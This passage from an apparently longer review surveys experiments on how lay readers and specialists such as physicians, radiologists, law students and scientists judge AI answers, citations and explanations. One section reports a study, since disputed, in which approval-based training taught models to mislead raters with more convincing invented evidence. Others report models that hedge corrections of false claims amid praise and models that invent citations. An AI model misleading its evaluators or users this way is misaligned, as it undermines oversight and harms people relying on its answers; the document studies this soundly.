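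The researchers did not tell participants which system had produced the answers, and both versions of a wrong answer contained the same error. The experiment therefore tests only the wording of short answers, not the effects of a chatbot's reputation or of a conversation with it. It also shows that people quickly lower their trust when told an answer was wrong, but readers of scholarly answers seldom get such feedback.

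### Explanations on a law-school admission test

Explanations can help readers find errors when they have everything they need to check the answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions each from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants saw ChatGPT-5's answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. The four groups of 20 differed in what came with each answer.

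| What participants saw | Correct AI answers accepted | AI errors recovered | Participants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The group with the model's explanations did best on every measure, and was the only one to beat the model's score of 60%. It still failed to recover from more than half of the model's errors. To recover from an error, a participant had to reject the model's answer and choose the right one, so some participants who failed may have noticed the mistake but picked another wrong option. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the 72.5% score people could have achieved alone.

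An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader without specialist knowledge can check whether each step of the explanation is sound by comparing it with the text. Explanations did not help in the same way with abstract visual puzzles, on which Cohen and colleagues tested another 100 people. Those who saw explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 16.2% of errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw another model's probabilities, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

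In a third study, 27 people tried to solve such puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation of it in words or as a heat map. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised their confidence.

The LSAT result also depends on the model's accuracy. If people kept accepting 89.2% of right answers and correcting 47.5% of wrong ones, they would outscore any model that was right less than about 81% of the time. With a model that was right 93% of the time, they would score only about 86%, because they would reject more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Both rates would probably change with a better model, but the calculation shows that people can be good at spotting errors and still do worse than if they had accepted every answer.

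### Medical decisions in the Oxford trial

Multiple-choice experiments give the model a complete question, whereas patients have to work out what to ask. A large randomised trial suggests that this is a serious obstacle. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as being a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might be responsible.

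The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web), or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

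In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

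Participants also failed to use much of the good advice they received. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. They showed both underreliance and overreliance, passing over correct suggestions and keeping wrong ones. Telling them to trust the models more would not have solved the problem, because about two thirds of the suggestions were wrong.

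The trial's models are old, since participants used them between August and October 2024 and *Nature Medicine* did not publish the results until February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether their users will do better too. In August 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) still cited the trial as evidence about patients. It points out that medical tests usually present a case in an orderly form, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to get the details from the patient by asking questions. A model that asked better questions might close much of the gap between its score and its users' scores.

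Researchers can't easily avoid the expense of recruiting people by simulating them with a language model. When Bean and colleagues had another language model play the patient, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did. The simulated users' results also did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a much smaller study, compared how physicians and lay people rated chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more accurate and complete than those of Claude and Gemini. The ten lay people, whose average age was about 25, rated all three favourably and saw little difference between them. They also tended to find the ChatGPT answers that physicians rated most accurate and complete harder to understand.

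### Citations, hedges and inconsistencies

Changing how answers look might help lay readers if they judge answers mainly by appearance. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies of AI advice, many of which tested such changes. They report that people rely less on wrong answers that cite sources or contain noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations alone can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues think this may be because sources make an answer easier to check, while explanations make it feel complete without making it easier to judge.

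Anyone can see when two sentences contradict each other, so inconsistencies can alert a lay reader to a model's errors, but the reader can't detect errors this way when the model is consistently wrong.

General warnings have little effect on whether people follow a model's advice. In one experiment in the review, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, though the evidence is limited. Most of these experiments measured only whether people followed the advice, so when a warning failed, it is unclear whether people never doubted the advice, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error.

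A hedge can prompt people to check a source. In a pilot with only six people, reported in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some answers and linked each answer to either a supporting page or an unrelated one. Participants opened the source for 70% of hedged answers and 30% of the rest. When they opened it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one. Over all trials, however, they accepted answers with unrelated sources almost as often as those with supporting ones, about 55% against 60%. Sohn and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that a citation raises trust even when it is irrelevant, unless the reader opens it.

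In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what participants could look up. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, instead let 199 people use any website or other chatbot, and used a browser extension to record the pages they visited. Each person answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. People still accepted wrong answers, and some rejected right ones. Some people always checked and others never did, and whether they checked depended more on their existing trust in chatbots than on the answer they were given.

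When a chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more if its style was warm and friendly than if it was neutral. Those who consulted another AI system tended to be more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Participants chose their own sources, so this is only a correlation, and those who asked a second system may have been better at the task anyway.

One of the six questions was which country has the most forest per head. The right answer was Suriname when the experiment ran, but it had changed to Guyana by the end of November. A participant who found a good source for Suriname would have passed the support check, but a reader relying on that source a little later would have been wrong.

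### Training on human approval

Developers tune models partly on people's ratings, so anything that makes wrong answers persuasive to raters could become more common through training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, tunes a model to score well on a reward model that stands in for human raters.

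The experiments used two small models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming. For the first task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. For the second, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

Training barely improved the accuracy of the model's outputs, but it led people to approve more of them. On questions about passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with one built for the task. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent as much time as before, so reduced effort does not explain the change. Before training, the model sometimes argued for one option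 and ended up defending another, which people noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They still regard it as clearly true that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but the rise of about 24 points for wrong answers is not a reliable estimate of what normal training does.

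The human half of the experiment is less affected, because people who had the source in front of them still approved between 65% and 70% of the wrong answers, whatever produced those answers. Checking whether a source supports an answer can fail when the reader has only three minutes to read several thousand words.

### False claims that users bring

Lay readers' questions often contain a mistake. If a student asks for reading on a false claim, a specialist would normally point out the error before recommending anything. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, do the same. The researchers inserted false statements from exam questions in five languages into requests from a student studying for an exam or a professor looking for papers.

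The models challenged the false claim in 65.3% of their replies to such requests. Most challenged it less often than when a user directly asked whether the statement was true, so they often failed to mention an error that they could identify. They also challenged a claim less often when the user said it came from a textbook than when it came from a friend. Corrections tended to be less explicit for professors than for students. That could be a problem for professors asking about a field outside their own, who may know as little as a student but get a less explicit correction.

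Even when the replies contained a correction, it could be hard to recognize. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three disagreed with the user. Disagreement was mixed with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of all replies and in 60.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To find out whether people notice, the researchers showed such replies to 300 crowdworkers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Participants rated the accuracy of a false statement, read a model's reply, listed search terms they might take from it, and rated the statement again. The researchers disguised the study's purpose, so participants were not looking for errors.

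Among English and German speakers, only replies that plainly called a false statement false reliably lowered its rating. Even after these replies, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. After indirect corrections, such as calling a claim "an oversimplification", the figures were below 29% for both groups. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first agreed and then hinted at a problem had a significant effect. The researchers don't have a firm explanation for this difference, and the Chinese speakers also had more education than the other participants.

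When the researchers made each reply begin with "Wait a minute", the models challenged more false statements, but they also challenged some true ones. Users who think to doubt a claim can get much of the same benefit by asking whether it is true before asking what to read about it.

Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that models may not acknowledge that a user holds a false belief. This sounds similar to misinforming the user but is a different problem, because a model could acknowledge the belief correctly and still leave the user misinformed.

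### From paid tasks to scholarship

These experiments are good evidence about what changes people's minds. Where researchers assigned wordings at random, a difference in confidence between readers who saw "I am sure" and readers who saw "I am not sure" must come from the wording or from chance. Surveys and case reports can't separate causes this way. The effects probably run in the same direction for scholarly questions, because a lay reader has even less basis for judging an answer about a medieval charter than a quiz participant has for judging a trivia answer.

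The sizes of the effects carry over less well. Researchers usually made 40% or 50% of the answers wrong to get enough errors to study, while the best current models give a false definite answer to perhaps one in four or one in fourteen specialist questions. People who rarely meet an error may stop looking for them. They may also be right to accept more answers, as the calculation from the LSAT results suggests.

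Paid participants have different reasons to be careful than scholars or students do. Yazan and colleagues paid people ten pence for each question they answered, and nobody risked their reputation by getting a question about the forests of Suriname wrong. A historian about to publish a date has more at stake and can spend a day checking it. But *Pushback in a Haystack* notes that many crowdworkers have experience judging AI output and an incentive to pay attention, so a tired student might do worse than they did.

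The tasks also leave out much of what a scholar has to check. Steyvers and colleagues told people not to look up the trivia answers, which ruled out the existence check and the support check. The LSAT questions required only a soundness check. None of the experiments asked people to judge whether a claim was complete or accepted in its field, and the change from Suriname to Guyana was an accident. The experiments also didn't look separately at professors working outside their subfield, who know how to read a paper and often know whom to ask.

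## Experiments with specialists

Specialists ought to judge a model's answers better than lay readers, because they can compare each answer with what they already know. Most of the experiments that test this are in medicine, where researchers can recruit trained people and give them cases with agreed answers. The specialists caught some wrong answers but accepted many others, and they rejected a good deal of correct advice.

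### Dermatologists and cited answers

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) came closest to how scholars use models, because participants had to read the sources behind each answer. The participants were 46 physicians who worked in dermatology in 21 countries. Three were still in specialist training, and 20 had finished it at least ten years earlier. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for a total of 736 decisions.

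The physician first chose an answer alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system built on European clinical guidelines and a standard textbook, along with the passages it cited. The physician rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers highlighted relevant sentences, hid the names of the sources, and reminded physicians at every rating to judge the passage separately from whether they believed the answer. The invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

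The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46, 37 improved and one got worse. As a group, they changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

Chanda and colleagues calculated two rates to see how physicians used the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians adopted the model's answer when they had been wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they had been right and the model was wrong. A physician who copied every answer would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and one who ignored the model would do the reverse. The physicians scored about 64% on both, but the rates varied greatly with what they thought of the citations.

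| | Thought a citation supported the model's answer | Thought none did | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice adopted | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 110 of 171 (64.3%) |
| Wrong advice resisted | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Wrong advice accounts for 17 of the 23 harmful changes. In the other six, the physician gave up a correct answer that the model had also given.

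### Why the support check failed

In 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed to have a supporting citation, the physician switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In most of these cases, the physician probably misjudged what the passage established, though a passage might occasionally support an answer that the researchers marked as wrong, because a textbook can be mistaken and an exam's official answer can be out of date. Chanda and colleagues describe passages about the right disease and the right drug that lack the fact needed to settle the question. The passages were real, so an existence check would have found nothing wrong. The support check should have caught the problem, but it failed because the physicians assumed that a source on the same subject supported the answer.

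Chanda and colleagues blame the display of citations more than the physicians' judgement, because a citation makes a wrong answer look well founded. But they also write that the physicians could not reliably tell whether a passage proved the answer or was only on the same topic, which is what the check was meant to establish.

The physicians' ratings did help identify wrong answers. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and the model was right on 92.9% of those where a majority saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the rest. These percentages imply that the majority found no support for 13 of the 24 wrong answers and 25 of the 168 right ones. Rejecting every answer without majority support would therefore have caught 54% of the errors, but also rejected 15% of the right answers. The error rate would have fallen from 12.5% among all the answers to 7.1% among those that remained.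 The researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes a question. The specialist in the earlier worked example caught nine errors in ten, which now looks too high for such a quick check.

It was reasonable for the physicians to defer to the model when they saw support. In the 144 cases where they saw support and only one of the two had the right answer, the model was right in 121. The physicians had no way to recognise the other 23, where deferring meant giving up a correct answer for a wrong one.

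The study has several weaknesses as evidence that citations cause overreliance. Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to accept it may have been more likely to see support in the passages. The groups are also small. The 95% confidence interval for resistance runs from 17% to 53% where physicians saw support and from 79% to 100% where they did not, so the difference is probably real but its size is uncertain. Some of the 110 corrections may have come from reconsidering the questions rather than from the model's help, and the study had no comparison group that reconsidered them without the model.

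The researchers chose Llama-4 Scout to answer the questions because a clinic could run it on its own computers, but it was not a leading model. GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 93.0% with the same retrieval system on the larger set of questions from which the study took its sample. A better model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to catch, but the study can't show whether they would catch a larger or smaller share of those errors.

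### Lay people, medical students and primary care physicians

On 4 August 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by researchers at MIT, Columbia and elsewhere that compared lay people with physicians. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes two experiments with photographs of skin. In one, 623 lay people had to tell melanoma, a dangerous cancer, from harmless moles. In the other, which was harder, 153 primary care physicians typed in up to three possible diagnoses for conditions that included Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin.

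Image classifiers made the diagnoses in both experiments. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it, some also saw a heat map or similar photographs, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V explained whatever diagnosis the classifier produced, even when it was wrong. When the classifier labelled one harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match in shape.

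Lay people who read these explanations gained 13.4 percentage points in accuracy when the classifier was right and lost 21.1 when it was wrong. With the diagnosis alone, they gained 8.6 points and lost 14.6. The researchers had fixed the classifier's accuracy at ten images out of twelve, so the gains outweighed the losses. If the gains and losses from the explanations stayed the same, the explanations would lower overall accuracy once the classifier was right less than about 61% of the time.

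The AI's wrong diagnoses had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu tells Zewe that this is because clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas lay people use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

This result is weak evidence for that claim, though the claim may be true. The physicians put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases when they worked alone. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the classifier's wrong diagnosis loses no accuracy, so the figures would look much the same whether physicians had rejected the bad advice or followed it.

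Xu and colleagues tried to address the difference in difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They labeled participants "deferential" if they got no case right when the classifier was wrong, and found more of them among the students. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as evidence that clinical experience is protective. But the label also covers a student who ignored the classifier and didn't know the answers. Since students know less dermatology, more of them would get the label even if they thought as independently as the physicians.

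The primary care physicians were not quite specialists for these questions, and unusual skin diseases are hard to diagnose from a single photograph, so a low score is understandable. The system raised their share of correct first diagnoses by about 21 percentage points. Explanations also helped them judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with GPT-4V's explanations and 0.08 without any AI. The lay participants' confidence became less accurate when an explanation supported a wrong diagnosis.

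Whether participants saw the classifier's diagnosis before or after giving their own made no difference to final accuracy. The order did seem to affect deference, which was 19 points more common among physicians who read GPT-4V's explanations before making a diagnosis than among those who read them afterwards. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. This is probably sensible, but every physician in the CORA study did so, and they still abandoned right answers for wrong ones that seemed to have support.

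### Physicians given wrong advice

Natural errors are rare and vary in how easy they are to spot, so some researchers insert errors deliberately. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial to measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course covering what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

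*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the difference may understate the effect on those who read the wrong advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points.

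The trial compared wrong advice with mostly right advice and had no group that worked without AI. Part of the 14-point difference comes from help that the group given wrong advice didn't get, so those physicians would not necessarily have scored 14 points higher without ChatGPT. The trial does show that physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output could still be misled by its errors.

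A follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. The remedy combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT is on standard tests with a score and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw both parts scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The experiment can't show how much each part helped, but a rating for each case probably helps more than a general accuracy figure because physicians can use it to decide which recommendations to doubt. General warnings did little in most of the experiments that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

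Experience seems to help physicians resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 50 mammograms to 27 radiologists. The radiologists thought that an AI product had suggested the category for each scan, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves and made the first ten correct to build trust. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not use a language model, and a category alone gives a reader less to examine than a written argument does.

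*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) varied how GPT-4's answers were presented and left its errors in place. The study gave 20 cases with scans to 101 American radiologists, who had 13.6 years of medical experience on average. A control group worked without a model. The others saw GPT-4's answer as a diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

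| What radiologists saw | Model's accuracy | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed | Gain over control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 |
| List of five | 65% (first choice) | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges arise because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately.

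Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's errors, which may be true compared with the list. But radiologists who saw a bare diagnosis followed wrong diagnoses just as rarely as those who saw the reasoning, so finding errors can't explain the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a bare answer. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed right diagnoses more often than those who saw a bare diagnosis, and the model also made fewer errors when it had to reason in steps. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant.

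A list of possible diagnoses is a worrying format because it closely resembles good practice. Doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, and a list of five may give the impression that nothing is missing. A scholar who asks for the main interpretations of a document and receives five could easily make the same mistake.

### Correct advice rejected

The dermatologists lost more answers through underreliance than through overreliance, although overreliance gets most of the attention. They rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected a wrong answer, and they abandoned right answers for wrong advice in 17. By the published counts, the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), and the dermatologists' final answers were right in 608. They were right in 31 decisions where the model was wrong, and wrong in 67 where it was right.

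Even the specialists' caution about unsupported answers made them miss correct ones. When they saw no support for the model's answer and either they or the model was right, the model was right in 50 of 75 cases. A careful reader should want evidence before abandoning a considered opinion, but on these questions the model often gave the right answer without a convincing source.

Other trials have found the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those with conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Later results have been better for physicians who use models. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved physicians' decisions about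 managing patients but slowed them down. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, a model improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it for a first or a second opinion. Physicians with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

Distrust of algorithms is one likely reason. Medical Economics reports that people override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. Physicians may also have good reasons for their doubts, since they are still responsible for the patient when they follow advice without seeing the evidence for it. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians judge models' clinical reasoning, found that their scepticism often came from being unable to see how a model had gathered its evidence.

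These results don't justify copying the model's answers. The dermatology questions came from exams, and the researchers used only the fewer than half for which the retrieval system rated its evidence as sufficient. On questions about newly published case reports, Llama 4 scored 62.2% with retrieval. That score is not directly comparable because those questions had no list of options. Still, a physician who had learned from the exam questions to copy every answer would do badly if real cases were more like the new reports. In the Pakistani trials, anyone who copied the altered advice would have got half the cases wrong.

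### Law students and lawyers

Lawyers' work is closer to humanities scholarship because it depends on finding sources, reading them and arguing from them. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster at realistic legal tasks but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Newer tools helped more. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to use o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model; Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources; or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and they raised productivity in five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Work done with Vincent AI contained no more hallucinations than work done without AI. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper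 analysis, but AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that it also introduced hallucinations. The students handed in work containing these errors, so they had either missed them or not checked for them.

A second trial, by four professors at the University of Minnesota, tested whether using a model weakens a student's own reasoning. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, about 100 students had 75 minutes to summarise a legal rule on restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands, drawing on five sources. One group used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other worked alone. Then, without AI, everyone answered questions and applied the rule to a client's problem. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their advice with Gemini.

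Students who had used Gemini at the start wrote summaries that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and also did better on the client's problem when they no longer had it. In the revision, weak drafts often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. That looks like overreliance by students who had already done good work, though some of the decline may be chance. A draft that scores unusually well probably owes something to luck, so its next version will tend to score lower whoever revises it. Because nobody revised without AI, it is impossible to tell how much of the decline Gemini caused.

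Students are not yet specialists, and the subject was new to them. The evidence about practising lawyers is less controlled. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a test in which experienced public defenders in New Jersey put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies. They found problems in 66% of the outputs, including invented citations and failure to handle fine legal distinctions. These lawyers were looking for faults, so the test does not measure how many of these problems they would have noticed while preparing a case under pressure.

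### Knowing an answer and checking one

A specialist sometimes rejects a wrong answer because they already know the right one. *Do I Trust the AI?* gives the example of a model that suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure. A physician who knows that extra fluid can overload a weak heart sees the danger without checking a source. But people usually consult a model about things they don't know, and then a specialist has to judge the answer by its sources and reasoning. That is a different skill from recognizing an error in familiar material, and a person may be much better at one than the other.

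Most of these experiments are better at measuring the effect of prior knowledge. Chanda and colleagues measured resistance only among physicians who had chosen the right answer before they saw the model's. These physicians kept their answer in about two thirds of cases, so prior knowledge gave them partial protection. Some may have only guessed right, which is easy on a multiple-choice question, and would have had little reason to keep their answer.

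Both the physician and the model were wrong in another 44 cases, and the published counts imply that none of these physicians later found the right answer. A few physicians may have noticed that the model's answer was poor, but the test could not record this because everyone had to choose an option.

To measure checking on its own, researchers would have to compare how often specialists who don't know an answer adopt right answers and how often they adopt wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues report that physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 64.3% of the time, but not how often they adopted wrong advice. If that rate was also about 64%, they were not distinguishing good advice from bad. The support ratings suggest that physicians could do so to some extent, but those ratings also mix physicians who knew the answer with physicians who didn't.

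How hard an answer is to check probably matters as much as the person's training. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that users generally defer more when an answer is harder to confirm. Experts who grade answers about their own papers can check them most easily, because they know what they wrote. A number theorist who asks a model for a lemma that nobody has proved before can't check it from memory and has to work through the proof.

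## Experts testing models on their own subjects

An author who asks a model about their own paper knows the right answer before the model replies. Several research teams and a number of individual scholars have used this advantage to test models. A specialist writes questions about the subject they know best and marks the model's answers. The questions can be harder than an outsider would think to ask, and nobody has to prepare an answer key.

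Tests like this show what kinds of errors models make on specialist questions. They can also show which errors a specialist notices, but only if another check, such as a second marker or a checklist, finds the ones the specialist misses. Otherwise, the missed errors count as right answers. The tests provide little evidence about reliance, since the specialist doesn't need the answer and knows that the model is being tested.

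*Credible Without Credit* (Peskoff and Stewart, 2023) is an early example. Ten experts, in subjects from toxicology to opera, each wrote ten questions and graded the answers from ChatGPT and YouChat, a chatbot built for search. The answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, but their accuracy was uneven. For accuracy, 111 of the 200 answers received one of the top two grades and 38 received one of the bottom two. Most answers cited no source. The neuroscientist gave one answer full marks for accuracy although it cited a journal article that neither she nor the researchers could find. Both chatbots are now out of date, but experts in later tests overlooked references in much the same way.

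### Scientists marking answers about their own papers

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a test using 68 questions that two scientists on the research team wrote about nine of their own papers, on aircraft noise and on ways of testing materials without damaging them. A retrieval system picked out relevant sentences from the papers, and Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model, wrote answers from them. The researchers told it to use nothing else and to say when the sentences didn't contain the answer.

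The two scientists commented on every answer. They and the system's developer then labelled the errors separately, and the whole team sorted the labels into 20 patterns in seven categories.

| Category | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Entirely wrong; partly wrong; padded with irrelevant material |
| Invented content | One pattern with seven kinds: terms, numbers, equations, technical properties, outside knowledge, page or table numbers, citation details |
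| Incomplete answer | Major omissions; missing details; failure to connect text with tables and figures |
| Question interpretation | Misunderstood the question; answered a different one |
| Synthesis | Linked a finding to no clear paper; confused the order of events; treated papers in isolation; credited one paper with another's content |
| Formatting | Wordiness; wrong notation; poor language; inconsistent references |
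| System failure | Limits of the model; failure to retrieve the right passage; badly structured data |

One question was about how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer gave a place and a year, and reported that only 8 of 185 microphones had needed replacing. The scientist who knew the project called this accurate but labelled it incomplete and a chronological error, because it left out the main test, which came first and taught the team most of what they learned about improving the array. The developer wrote that the answer lacked detail and crucial information, but did not see that the sequence of tests was wrong. The researchers overstate the difference, since both people noticed a gap. But only the scientist, who had written the paper, knew what was missing, and a reader who used the answer to repeat the work would have started with the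 wrong test.

Other errors would have been even harder for an outsider to notice. When asked about "BVI noise", which helicopter engineers know as blade-vortex interaction, the system expanded the letters as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave a consistent explanation based on that mistake. When asked how diffractive optics are made, it described their properties and uses instead. The scientist found nothing false in that reply, but it did not answer the question. The system also reported that the papers did not state which microphone design the engineers had developed, although the whole purpose of the paper was to explain that design. A lay reader would probably have believed the system and looked elsewhere.

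In the second phase, ten more scientists, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, each wrote 12 questions about three of their own papers. They first criticised the answers freely, thinking aloud, and then went through them again with a list of 34 questions based on the error patterns. In the free round, all ten noticed that the system had misread parts of their papers, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one set out to check whether the citations were correct, and another noticed a false citation by chance because the error was in the scientist's own name.

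The study's table shows that eight scientists found invented citation details with the list, but the text names only five. Martin-Boyle and colleagues say the list appeared to help. The scientists always used it on their second reading, and no comparison group read the answers twice without it, so some of the new finds may have come from rereading. The scientists also found the list's 34 questions tiring, and people tend to stop using a checklist that tires them.

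These scientists compared equations and measurements with the papers, which few other people could have done as well, but they skipped the easier check of whether the references existed. They may not have known that models invent references, and they had little time. Authors may also regard a citation to their own paper as a formality. The sample was only ten, so the true share of such scientists who would check that references exist could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. But the neuroscientist in 2023 and the dermatologists who accepted a passage on the right subject as proof suggest that the problem isn't limited to NASA's Langley Research Center, where the team recruited these ten.

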